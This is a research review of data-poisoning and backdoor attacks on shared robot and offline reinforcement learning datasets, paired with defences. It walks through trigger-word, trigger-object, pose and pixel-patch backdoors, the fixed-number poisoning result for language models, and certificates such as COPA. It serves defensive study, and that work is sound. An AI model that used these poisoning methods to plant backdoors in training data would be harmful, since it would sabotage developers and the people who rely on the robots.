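SCAB attacks live training through an external agent that reacts to the learner. A fixed dataset can't react, so the attack applies to shared datasets only by analogy. But a contributor could record games between two agents, control both of them, and have one lose on purpose whenever the other shows the behavior the attacker wants to teach. Every state, action and reward in the recording would be genuine. Liu and colleagues don't test this version. It would need data in which agents interact, such as games or driving in traffic. The robots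 in the MuJoCo benchmarks move alone.

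## Does the attack work on the robot data that people share, and do larger pools dilute it?

Nobody seems to have tested CSDPC, the attack that erases rare behaviour, on the robot demonstrations that people pool online. Backdoors work on this kind of data, and in some experiments three to ten poisoned recordings were enough. But those experiments used a few hundred recordings, while the public pools hold tens of thousands. A larger pool protects developers if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of bad recordings is enough.

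### What carries over when there are no rewards

Most pooled robot data now trains vision-language-action (VLA) models, which learn to follow written instructions by imitating demonstrations. One large source is Open X-Embodiment, which grew out of work by 21 institutions, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). At the hobbyist end, *SmolVLA* (2025) describes a small model pretrained on community recordings.

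Rewards are often missing from this data even where they once existed. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) offers the same simulated demonstrations in two formats, but the LeRobot version omits the reward for each step, so anyone who wants to train on rewards has to download the other version.

As in the offline reinforcement learning threat model, strangers can contribute, each controls only a small share of the pool, and they have to avoid notice. The parts of that model that depend on rewards or value estimates, including reward tampering and choosing rows by TD error, no longer apply. But false actions may do more harm, because an imitator has no reward signal to show that a recorded action was bad.

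Thin coverage is also still a problem in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, which keeps only successful episodes and does not systematically cover recovery from failure. CSDPC edits only states and actions, so an attacker could in principle use it to alter the few recoveries in such a pool. The published attacks on VLA models described below all plant backdoors instead.

### A trigger word on a physical arm

Bühler and Schutera ran the experiment closest to the community setting. They trained SmolVLA to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square using an SO-101, a cheap robot arm popular with hobbyists. They recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each, using 320 for training and 80 for testing.

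To make a poisoned episode, they took a clean one, put the word "!Imperio" in front of the instruction and replaced every action with the same fixed joint position. They then trained three models, adding zero, one or three of these episodes to the 320 clean ones. Each model attempted the task 30 times with a normal instruction and 90 times with the trigger word at the front, in the middle or at the end. An attempt counted as a success if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

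| Poisoned episodes added | Share of the data | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0.3% | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | about 50% | 0% |

The top row shows that the trigger word nearly halves the success rate of an unpoisoned model, presumably because the model has never seen an instruction like it. The strange word alone therefore accounts for about half of the drop from the normal 50% to 6.7% that the abstract reports. The fair comparison is between the unpoisoned model's 27.8% with the trigger and the poisoned model's 6.7%, or 25 and 6 successes out of 90.

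If the trials were independent, that gap is too large to be explained by chance in the trials. But only one model was trained at each level, and two training runs could produce models that differ in how much an unfamiliar word disrupts their performance. Bühler and Schutera also compared the models' predicted joint positions with the held-out recordings. With one poisoned episode, the predictions were as accurate with the trigger word as without it, so this model had not learned to go to the attacker's position. It moved roughly as it should but failed to complete the task, which is also what one would expect from a clean model disrupted by an unfamiliar word.

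The result for three episodes is much stronger. The arm locked into a fixed position in response to the word, which confusion alone wouldn't produce. It also locked when the word was in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although the poisoned episodes had it only at the front. But Bühler and Schutera didn't test this model with a different nonsense word, so it may have learned to freeze at any strange word rather than at this one.

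They call the attack stealthy because normal performance stays near 50%. But with 30 attempts per model, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, so the tests could have missed a moderate drop. Anyone who played the video would also notice the poisoned data, because each false episode shows one frozen image and the recorded command never changes.

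These results all come from one task, one model and one desk. They are good evidence that three bad episodes can disable a small fine-tuned model on command.

### Making the robot do a different task

It is easier for an attacker to stop a robot than to make it do a chosen task. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tried to make a robot ignore its instruction whenever a certain object was in view, and instead pick up that object and put it somewhere. In their main example, the robot has to put a cup on a plate. It must approach, grasp, lift and release the cup and leave it standing, so causing a single well-timed wrong movement isn't enough.

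They replaced five of 500 demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and adapted two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, to the same 1% limit. These are the results for the model OpenVLA-OFT on one group of ten tasks.

| Training data and method | Instructed task done, no cup | Instructed task failed, cup present | Attacker's task done, cup present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
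| GoBA | 86.2% | 93.6% | 7.6% |
| BackdoorVLA | 91.6% | 87.4% | 14.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | 95.2% | 96.2% | 86.4% |

Unlike the trigger word in the Lego experiment, the trigger cup did almost no harm by itself, since a clean model failed only 5.6% of the time with it in view. All three attacks ruined performance on the instructed task, but only the new one reliably got the cup onto the plate. The older attacks nearly always sent the arm towards the cup but usually failed at a later stage.

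The new attack, however, needs much more than a poisoned upload. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see inside the model and who also runs the training, with separate sets of added weights for the clean and the poisoned demonstrations. A malicious data provider has no such control. Their ablation gives a rough idea of how well the attack works without it. The attacker's task succeeded 68.8% of the time with ordinary mixed training and a cup whose appearance they had optimised against the model, but only 20.4% of the time with the full training method and an ordinary cup. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the object's design, and a data provider might achieve some of it by using a public model as a surrogate. Nobody has tested this, and the success rate would probably be lower than 68.8%, because Huang and colleagues optimised the cup against the victim's own model.

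They also tested the attack on a physical robot arm, using four tasks with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations each. A single model did all four tasks, so eight of its 808 training demonstrations were poisoned. With a blue cup on the table, the arm failed at its instructed task in 72 of 80 attempts and completed the attacker's task in 46. Without the cup, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a clean model.

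BackdoorVLA, an attack introduced in *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is a better match for the data provider because it alters only the demonstrations, not the training method. Its trigger combines an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction. When the researchers poisoned 4% of the demonstrations for a physical Franka arm, the arm carried out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions half the time and had a 60% success rate on normal tasks. In simulation, the phrase alone worked better than the object alone (67% against 46%) and slightly better than the two together.

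Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 61% in simulation on the original OpenVLA model with 2% of the demonstrations poisoned. Huang and colleagues' adapted version of the same attack reached only 11% with 1% poisoned. There may be a threshold between the two poisoning rates, but the target tasks and training settings also differ, so the 11% result doesn't prove that data-only attacks fail at a 1% poisoning rate.

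### Triggers in a pose or a patch

In *State Backdoor*, the trigger is the robot arm's starting pose. The poisoned demonstrations pair a slightly shifted starting pose with the reverse of each correct action. The experiments cover five physical tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a peg in a hole, with 100 recordings per task and 10% of them poisoned. Across five models, the robot failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of attempts that began from the trigger pose. Without the trigger, the success rate fell by less than four percentage points.

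There is no figure for a clean model starting from the trigger pose, and the Lego experiment shows why one is needed. The simulated results raise a further doubt. On long tasks, one poisoned model succeeds 48.3% of the time without the trigger and fails 51.7% of the time, but its reported "attack success" is only 45.7%. If attack success is the share of triggered attempts that fail, as defined, the robot did slightly better with the trigger than without it.

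Someone also has to put the arm into the pose. The paper suggests a maintenance technician could do this, but a technician would have many other ways to sabotage a robot.

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, repeated the attack on two LeRobot datasets, using SmolVLA and a 20% poisoning rate. It worked on 86% of test frames in one dataset and 74% in the other. They tested the model's predictions on recorded frames, not on a moving robot, but it is still useful that a second group got a similar result on community-style data. Syeda and Elmahallawy also tried two other attacks at a 2% poisoning rate and concluded that neither reliably implanted a backdoor. So the three Lego episodes don't show that every backdoor will work at 1%.

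The attack by Kalra et al. is harder to spot in the data because every recorded action is genuine. They took demonstrations from Car Racing, a simple video game with five possible actions, and added a red patch of 3 × 3 pixels to some of the frames in which the demonstrator had pressed the accelerator. A behavioural cloning policy trained on this data learned to associate the patch with accelerating. Altering 5% of the accelerator frames, or 2.31% of the dataset, made the policy accelerate 96% of the time when the patch appeared, compared with 31% without poisoning. The average score in normal driving hardly changed, at 839 instead of 841.

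The harm from the patch depended on when it appeared. Showing it at 100 random moments lowered the score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road is usually fine. Kalra et al. then showed it when the policy was almost certain to choose another action, such as turning. The average score dropped to −4,732, with a standard error of about 1,200. To cause that drop, an attacker has to watch the policy's outputs as it drives and change its camera image at the right time. The attacker in this study could also edit any frame in the dataset, which a contributor to a pool cannot do.

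### A fixed share or a fixed number?

None of these experiments can separate the effect of the share of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned recordings. Both rose together when Bühler and Schutera went from one poisoned recording to three, and they also rise together across the 2%, 4% and 10% rates that Li and colleagues compare. An experiment that separates them would need to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned recordings fixed.

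Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger training sets dilute poison in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish to each training set, then checked whether the phrase made the trained model produce gibberish. The attack didn't work with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

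In the main comparison, larger models were trained on more data, which could have hidden a dilution effect if larger models also learn backdoors more easily. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and this made little difference. They found the same in fine-tuning when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

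This is probably because clean data never contains the trigger, so it can't outweigh the poisoned examples. The same should hold for a robot backdoor with a rare trigger. If so, a larger pool would help much more against an attacker who wants to lower performance in general, because honest recordings of similar situations compete with the false ones.

### A pool ten times larger

Bühler and Schutera assume that an attacker needs a fixed share of the pool. Applying their 1% rate to the 22,900 community episodes behind SmolVLA, they estimate that an attacker would have to contribute about 230. This is close to the 250 documents in the language model study only by coincidence, since the 230 would grow with the pool while the 250 would stay the same.

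| What the attacker needs | Pool of 22,900 episodes | Pool of 229,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the episodes | 229 | 2,290 |
| 250 episodes, whatever the size | 250 (1.1%) | 250 (0.11%) |
| 3 episodes, whatever the size | 3 (0.013%) | 3 (0.0013%) |

If the attack depends on the share of episodes that are poisoned, growth dilutes it. Someone who had uploaded 230 episodes would have only a tenth of the necessary rate in the larger pool, and would need about 2,290. The average dataset in the smaller pool has about 48 episodes, so the attacker would have to upload roughly 48 datasets instead of five. This is only modest protection, since the most prolific contributor to the newer LeRobot pool supplied 57. If a fixed number of poisoned episodes is enough, growth gives no protection, and each bad episode becomes harder to find.

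The last row is the most alarming and the least certain. It isn't obvious whether a document should be compared with an episode or with a frame. Three episodes are far fewer than 250 documents, but an average episode in the pool has about 460 frames, so three episodes supply nearly 1,400 training examples.

The length of training matters as well. In the language experiments, the models went through their data once, so they trained on all 250 documents regardless of how much other text there was. Robot developers often train for a set number of steps instead, as Bühler and Schutera did with 40,000 steps in the final stage. With ten times as many clean episodes and the same number of steps, the model would train on each poisoned episode about a tenth as often, so the poisoned share of the data would matter. If the developer also trained ten times longer, each poisoned episode would come up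 as often as before. Either rule could therefore be right, depending on how the developer sets the length of training.

The timing of the poisoning is another reason to doubt that the Lego result would carry over to a big pool. The poisoned episodes in that experiment went into the last stage of training, after 100,000 steps on clean data. An attacker's contribution to a public pool usually enters training much earlier, and the user then fine-tunes the model on their own clean recordings. Clean fine-tuning tends to weaken backdoors, but slowly. In the cup experiment by Huang and colleagues, 5,000 steps of clean training lowered the attacker's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%, and some of that drop was probably a general loss of skill, because normal performance fell too. Souly and colleagues also found that clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

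A trigger word might not reach the model. *SmolVLA* used a vision-language model to replace contributors' inconsistent task descriptions with consistent ones, which could easily have deleted a trigger word such as "!Imperio". A visual or physical trigger, such as an object in the scene or an unusual starting pose, would have survived.

The poisoned and clean Lego episodes came from the same arm, cameras and desk, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would carry over to the other robots and rooms in a mixed pool.

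Bühler and Schutera say the attack's effect at the scale of a real pool is an open question, and no published robot experiment seems to have settled it. To test this, researchers could keep three poisoned episodes fixed while increasing the clean data from 320 episodes to 3,200 and then 32,000, once with a fixed number of training steps and once with training lengthened in proportion to the data. The existing community pool already has nearly enough clean episodes for this test.

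## What can a developer do without trusting every contributor?

Developers can't vet all 235 contributors to the newer LeRobot pool, but they can record where each row came from, train in ways that limit the effect of false rows and, in some simple tasks, prove how much poisoning an agent can withstand. The proofs give the strongest protection, but published ones typically cover only a few to about a hundred trajectories, and a prolific contributor may upload thousands.

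### Recording where the data came from

A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit in the file changes. If a host publishes a hash for each version of a dataset, developers can recompute it after downloading and detect any later change. A matching hash doesn't show that the original data were genuine, because an attacker could have falsified the rewards before uploading the file.

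A contributor can also sign the hash with a private key, so that nobody else can publish under that name. These measures and two others cover different kinds of tampering:

| Measure | What a developer can find out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version hash | Whether the file has changed since publication | False data in the first version |
| Signed contribution | Whether the holder of the contributor's key approved the file | False data from the contributor, or from someone who stole the key |
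| Published processing script | Whether a processor made edits that the script does not make | False data in the originals |
| Per-contributor record | Who supplied a row that turns out to be bad | Bad rows that nobody has found, and several accounts with one owner |

The cleaning script matters because even honest cleaning changes a file's hash. A developer can check a cleaned pool against the original hashes only if someone can rerun the script on the original files and get the same result.

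Records of who supplied each row are most useful after something has gone wrong. If one of 235 contributors has ruined an agent, the developer can leave out half the suspects, retrain, and see whether the damage disappears. Repeating this with the remaining suspects would find the culprit in about eight rounds, since 2⁸ is 256. This search would not find a backdoor, because a backdoored agent performs normally in tests.

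Simulated data allow a much stronger check, which isn't possible with data from a physical robot. The developer can start the simulator in the first recorded state, apply the recorded actions and compare the results with the file. If the developer has the same software and the simulator's full internal state, unaltered rows should match almost exactly, and small edits to a state or reward would stand out.

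In *dataRLsec*, Pandian and Kshetri (2026) propose combining a hash check with a small reference set of trajectories the developer knows are clean. Their software checks the reference set against a stored hash before training. If no hash exists, it saves one computed from the current copy, so it would accept a copy that an attacker had already changed.

The software then trains a classifier to tell reference trajectories from downloaded ones, and gives less weight to downloaded trajectories that look unlike the reference set. The usual weight is d/(1 − d), where d is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a trajectory belongs to the reference set. A trajectory with d = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, while one with d = 0.1 gets only 0.11 and would have little effect on behavioural cloning.

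Pandian and Kshetri give no test results for this defence and acknowledge that it may work poorly against finely crafted attacks. It could also cause some of the harm an attacker intends. If a useful recovery appears in 1% of honest trajectories, a reference set of 50 has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no examples. The classifier may then treat honest recoveries as foreign and give them little weight.

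### Retraining on clean data

A developer with some trusted data can also fine-tune a suspect agent on it. Gong and colleagues tested this on the agents with BAFFLE backdoors. They fine-tuned on the clean rows that the attack had overwritten, a tenth of the original dataset, for a tenth as long as the original training. They then showed the agents the trigger once every 20 steps.

After fine-tuning, the average return with the trigger rose by only 3.4% in Hopper, 8.1% in Half-Cheetah and 1.2% in the driving task, and fell by 0.9% in Walker2D. If these are percentages of the return before fine-tuning, fine-tuning recovered roughly a quarter of the return lost to the trigger in Half-Cheetah, and a twentieth or less in the other tasks.

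This fits the explanation that clean data without the trigger can't outweigh the poisoned examples. Fine-tuning should work better against an attack that lowers performance in general.

The developer could also discard the suspect agent and train a new one on the trusted rows alone. That would certainly remove the backdoor, but the new agent might be worse at its task because it would have only a tenth of the data. Gong and colleagues do not compare such an agent with a fine-tuned one, and a developer would need that comparison to decide whether fine-tuning is worth trying.

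### Training that tolerates false rows

Some algorithms accept that the file contains errors and try to limit their effect. An influential example is Robust IQL (RIQL), which Yang et al. published in 2024. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, explain that ordinary IQL copes fairly well with false states, actions and rewards, but that false next states can produce a few enormous training targets. RIQL reduces their influence with the Huber loss. For a TD error x and a threshold c, the loss is

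x² / (2c) if |x| ≤ c, and |x| − c/2 otherwise

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a row influences the value estimate. With c = 1, the slope is 0.5 for a row with an error of 0.5 and 1 for a row with an error of 30. Under the ordinary squared loss, ½x², the slope for the second row would be 30. RIQL also rescales the states and takes a cautious estimate from several value networks.

The Huber loss treats all large errors alike, whether they come from tampering or from genuine rows about something rare, so it might slow the learning of uncommon skills. It also offers little protection against false rows whose TD errors are small.

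Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, change the training procedure instead of the loss. Their idea is that corrupted data lead training to settings of the network that fit the file well but stop fitting after a tiny change. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for more stable settings in two steps:

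1. Move the network's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest.
2. Work out how to reduce the loss at that worse point, then apply the correction to the original weights.

They use SAM only for the network that estimates the value of a state, because it helped most there. Their tests corrupt 30% of the data for three robots, altering either states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards. The corruption is either random or chosen to be harmful according to a trained value network. Each score below is an average over the three robots and both types of alteration, on the D4RL scale.

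| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Harmful direction | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

SAM improved IQL in all 12 settings, but nearly half of the total gain under harmful corruption came from one Hopper result, which rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a standard deviation of 28 over three runs. SAM lowered RIQL's score in four of 12 settings, although Xu and Chen say it consistently improves both algorithms. Xu and Chen also varied the distance in the first step by robot, algorithm and kind of corruption, which a developer can't do without knowing how the data was altered.

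Even the improved scores can be far below normal. IQL with SAM scored 31.8 on Walker2D data with randomly changed states, whereas IQL scored 80.2 on clean data of the same type in the separate experiments on the policy contrast attack.

RPEX, a method from He and colleagues, is for developers who can continue training online. It keeps the offline policy fixed and trains a second policy beside it. At each step, each policy suggests an action, and RPEX usually picks the one with the higher estimated value. It also penalises actions that look worse than average, dividing the shortfall by the probability that the policy would choose the action. A shortfall of 2 gives a penalty of 4 for an action with a probability of 0.5, but 200 for one with a probability of 0.01. This helps RPEX avoid the unlikely, poor actions that corrupted data tend to put into a policy.

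In the main tests, random noise corrupts 30% of the offline data, and the online data with a probability of 50%. The noise can move each number in a state by up to one standard deviation, or replace a reward with a random value between −30 and 30. These are average scores over three robots, with states, actions, rewards or next states corrupted in separate tests:

| Offline algorithm | Before online training | Same algorithm continued online | Two policies, no penalty | RPEX |
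|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 44.5 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| RIQL | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

False states remained a problem. When the noise was in the states, Hopper agents that started from RIQL fell from 78.3 to 73.1 with RPEX, and Half-Cheetah agents only improved from 19.7 to 22.5. The test is harsher than the threat in one respect, because a malicious data provider normally can't corrupt the developer's own online data. But to use RPEX, the developer has to let a possibly poisoned agent act in its environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

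### Random corruption and aimed attacks

For rare behaviour, random corruption of 30% of a dataset may be milder than the 1% corruption in the main CSDPC experiments. In the invented driving log, CSDPC could alter all 100 braking sequences with a 1% budget, whereas randomly corrupting 30% of the rows would leave about 350 of the 500 steps in those sequences untouched.

Random noise also tends to cancel out over many rows, while an attacker can push related rows in the same direction. Xu and Chen's harmful-direction tests address this problem, but they do not target rare or influential rows. Targeting such rows greatly increased the damage in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

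So high scores under random corruption show that an algorithm can withstand faulty sensors and careless recording, but they are weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker who chooses which rows to corrupt. A direct test would train RIQL, with and without SAM, on files where an attacker has altered the rarest sequences or the rows with the highest TD errors. Neither of the 2025 papers includes such a test.

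Other robust methods try to find the false rows. Xu and Chen describe one, TRACER, which learns how states normally follow one another and looks for recorded transitions that don't fit. Detectors that check one row at a time miss these mismatches. But the model is trained on the same file, and it will be least accurate where honest examples are scarce.

### Letting separate policies vote

A certificate is a proved bound on how much harm a stated amount of poisoning can do. The bound holds for any attack that stays within that amount, however it is designed. *COPA* introduced the first practical certificates for poisoned offline reinforcement learning. It splits the dataset into groups, trains a separate policy on each, and chooses every action by a vote among the policies.

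Each trajectory is assigned to a group by a hash of its own contents. In the Atari experiments, the software adds up all the pixel values in a trajectory and divides the total by the number of groups. The remainder determines the group. Adding a false trajectory therefore can't move any of the others, and it can corrupt only one policy.

Suppose there are 50 policies, of which 32 vote to brake, 14 vote to accelerate and four vote for other actions. Each added trajectory can switch at most one vote from braking to accelerating, which reduces the lead of 18 by two. After nine additions the vote could be 23 to 23, so the outcome depends on the rule for ties. *COPA* breaks ties in favour of whichever action comes first in a fixed order. If braking comes first, the car still brakes after nine additions, but if accelerating comes first, only eight are safe. In general, the number of safe changes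 is

(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than one rival, the smallest result applies.

Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one change, but replacing one counts as two, because the altered version may have a different hash and be assigned to a different group. One policy then loses an honest trajectory and another gains a false one. In the braking example, the certificate therefore covers nine additions or removals but only four replacements.

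The theorem starts from a clean dataset, which the developer may not have, but the count works equally well starting from the downloaded file. If training is repeatable and the downloaded file differs from the honest one by no more changes than the certificate allows, the honest file would have produced the same action. That action may still be poor, since the certificate guarantees only that poisoning didn't cause it.

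A developer could calculate the margin at every step while the agent runs, and slow the car or call a person when the margin gets too small. This would work even for an input with a backdoor trigger, as long as the attacker had changed few enough trajectories. The calculation would be slow, though. In one version of the method, an episode of the game Freeway took 79 seconds with 50 policies and 2.5 seconds with a single ordinary policy.

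Votes are often close at the moments that matter most, such as when a ball is about to reach the paddle in the game Breakout. *COPA* therefore also tests policies that add up votes over several recent steps. In its worked example, six policies split three to three on the current step, so corrupting one policy could change the action. Over the last seven steps, the same policies cast 36 votes for the first action and 6 for the second. Even if two policies were corrupted, the first action would still win by at least 22 votes to 20.

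Adding up votes over several steps helps only if the right action rarely changes from one step to the next. In Freeway, where the player mostly keeps moving forwards, adding up votes over four steps did not lower the average score. In a motorway driving task, it cut the score from 29.1 to 13.4, because the car often has to change its action quickly.

Fifty policies can certify at most 25 changes, even if they all agree. The Freeway dataset in these experiments had 121,892 trajectories, so the largest certified number of changes equaled about 0.02% of the trajectories. More policies would raise the limit, but each would have less data to learn from.

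*COPA* also certifies a minimum return. For a given number of changes, it works out every action a poisoned policy might take, follows all the resulting paths, and reports the lowest return. The number of paths grows very quickly, so the experiments covered only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. The environment must be deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The actions must also come from a short list, which rules out robots that choose torques on a continuous scale.

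### Limiting each record's influence with noise

The multi-level defence by Liu and colleagues removes both restrictions for its guarantee on return. It uses differential privacy, which keeps a trained model from depending much on any one person's data. At each training step, the software caps how much any one row can affect the update, then adds random noise to the total. A second version caps the effect of a whole trajectory.

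If D₁ and D₂ are two datasets that differ by at most r changes, the training satisfies

Pr[result from D₁] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result from D₂] + δ

for any set of possible results. Small values of ε and δ mean that the two datasets lead to nearly the same distribution of policies. Allowing more changes makes ε larger, and adding more noise makes it smaller.

If the return always lies between 0 and b, a bound on the poisoned agent's average return follows:

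poisoned return ≥ e^(−ε) · (clean return − bδ)

With a clean return of 100, b = 200, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the poisoned agent's average return must be at least 60.5. Liu and colleagues get tighter bounds from a related formula based on Rényi differential privacy.

To certify individual actions, the method trains 50 agents with different noise and counts how many prefer each action. Suppose 80% prefer braking and 10% prefer accelerating, ignoring δ and the uncertainty from having only 50 agents. Poisoning can at most reduce braking's share to e^(−ε) × 80% and increase accelerating's to e^ε × 10%, so braking stays ahead if ε is below 1.04. The certified radius is the largest number of changes to the data for which braking is guaranteed to stay ahead. Like the vote in *COPA*, this action guarantee needs a short list of actions.

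The table shows average results for agents trained with DQN, a standard value-based algorithm.

| Game | Defence | Return on clean data | Radius in transitions | Radius in trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – | – |
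| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | – | 6.6 |

The abstract reports certified radii five times as large as COPA's. At similar returns, the average radius was nearly six times as large in Freeway but only 15% larger in Breakout. A developer can get a larger radius by adding noise, but the agent then plays worse. In Breakout, raising the noise from 1.5 to 2 roughly doubled the radius and lowered the return by a sixth.

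The abstract also says that in Freeway, the new method guarantees at least half the normal return with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But the new method's dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than one trajectory, so the COPA figure must refer to a different dataset. If it refers to the 121,892 trajectories in the original COPA experiments, the new method tolerates about 70 poisoned trajectories and COPA about 10, which is a sevenfold improvement rather than the nearly 900-fold one the percentages suggest.

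These guarantees cover much smaller changes than the attacks in this field make. A radius of 160 transitions is 0.008% of the two million in the Freeway file, while CSDPC alters 1% of a file. Counting trajectories doesn't help against an attacker who changes one row in each trajectory. If CSDPC can work with 100 altered steps, as one reading of the partial-access results suggests, an attack of that size would fall within the average Freeway radius. But nobody has tested CSDPC on Freeway.

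The guarantee on return has a more basic weakness. Liu and colleagues estimate the average return by playing 500 episodes in a clean environment, and a developer who can do that can already see how well the agent performs. The guarantee is more useful before collecting data, when the developer wants to know how much damage a few bad contributors could do. The guarantee also doesn't cover the return when a trigger is present.

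### Counting contributors

Neither defence fits the way people share data. The newer LeRobot pool averages 64 episodes per dataset, so a single upload could exceed the nine changes in the braking example. At that average, the most prolific contributor's 57 datasets would hold about 3,600 episodes.

A developer could assign data to groups by contributor, hashing the account name instead of the trajectory. All of an account's episodes would then go to the same group and influence only one vote. If an action won by 32 votes to 14 and ties were broken in its favour, nine malicious contributors could not change the result. Replacing an episode would no longer count double, because the new version would go to the same group as the old one.

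Each policy would have much less data to learn from. Splitting the LeRobot pool into 50 groups would give each policy about 1,000 episodes from four or five people, and some groups would be far larger than others. The policies might also disagree because their contributors had different cameras, tables and habits, which would make the votes closer and the certificates weaker.

This defence would harm rare skills most. If only five contributors had recorded how to recover from a stumble, at most five of the 50 policies could learn it. The other 45 could outvote them, and the defence would then remove the skill even if no contributor were malicious. Fewer, larger groups would reduce this problem, but with ten groups the defence could never tolerate more than five malicious contributors.

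The noise-based defence could also protect against whole contributors. Its trajectory version adapts DP-FedAvg, an algorithm designed to limit the influence of all of one user's data. But it is much easier to hide one trajectory among thousands than one contributor among 235. Training would need much more noise for the same guarantee, and the agent would perform worse.

Counting contributors fails if one person can open many accounts. In the braking example, ten accounts in the right groups could be enough to change the action. If the hash function is public, the attacker can try account names until enough of them fall into those groups. The host could prevent this by adding a secret key to the hash, but an attacker with enough accounts would still reach most of the groups.

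The host would therefore have to make extra identities harder to create, for example by checking documents or requiring a deposit. It could also accept everyone's data but give votes only to contributors whose identity it has checked. Either rule would make the collection less open, and an attacker with real accomplices could still get around it.

### Errors that no algorithm can avoid

Better algorithms can't remove the problem completely. Suppose a dataset covers 100 combinations of state and action equally, with rewards of 0 or 1. An attacker who alters 0.1% of the rows, all from one combination, changes 10% of that combination's records. This can raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.6, and the file then looks the same as an honest file in which the true average is 0.6.

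If the alternative action is worth 0.55, the right choice depends on which of the two files the developer has. The algorithm can't distinguish the files, so it must make the same choice for both and lose 0.05 on one of them. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

With d equally common combinations and a poisoning rate of ρ, the attacker can shift one average by up to dρ. Zhang et al. (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit of this form for models in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d features. In the worst case, the error of any algorithm is at least proportional to dρ, even if the attacker changes only rewards. They also proved that with incomplete coverage, no algorithm can adapt fully to an unknown ρ, and a developer who has just downloaded strangers' recordings doesn't know ρ.

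Robot data may have more features than trajectories, which would make guarantees that depend on d useless. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study problems in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, though the developer doesn't know which. Their results are upper bounds, which limit how badly a particular algorithm can do. For data that cover one good policy, they compare their bound with the one from Zhang et al.:

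- earlier bound: H³ · √(dκρ)
- sparse bound: H³ · √(sκρ)

H is the number of steps in an episode, κ measures how poorly the data cover the good policy, and ρ is the share of trajectories that the attacker corrupts. Both expressions leave out constants and logarithms. If only ten of 10,000 features matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller.

The bound is still too large to reassure a developer. For episodes of only ten steps, with s = 10, κ = 2 and 1% of trajectories corrupted, it is about 447, but no policy can fall short by more than 10 if each step earns at most 1. The bound drops below 10 only when fewer than one trajectory in 200,000 is corrupted.

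The best statistical guarantee also requires a search that takes too long when there are many features. Tran and colleagues offer a faster estimator, but the corruption term in its squared error grows with √ρ instead of ρ. At a poisoning rate of ρ = 1%, that term is 0.1 instead of 0.01, again ignoring constants.
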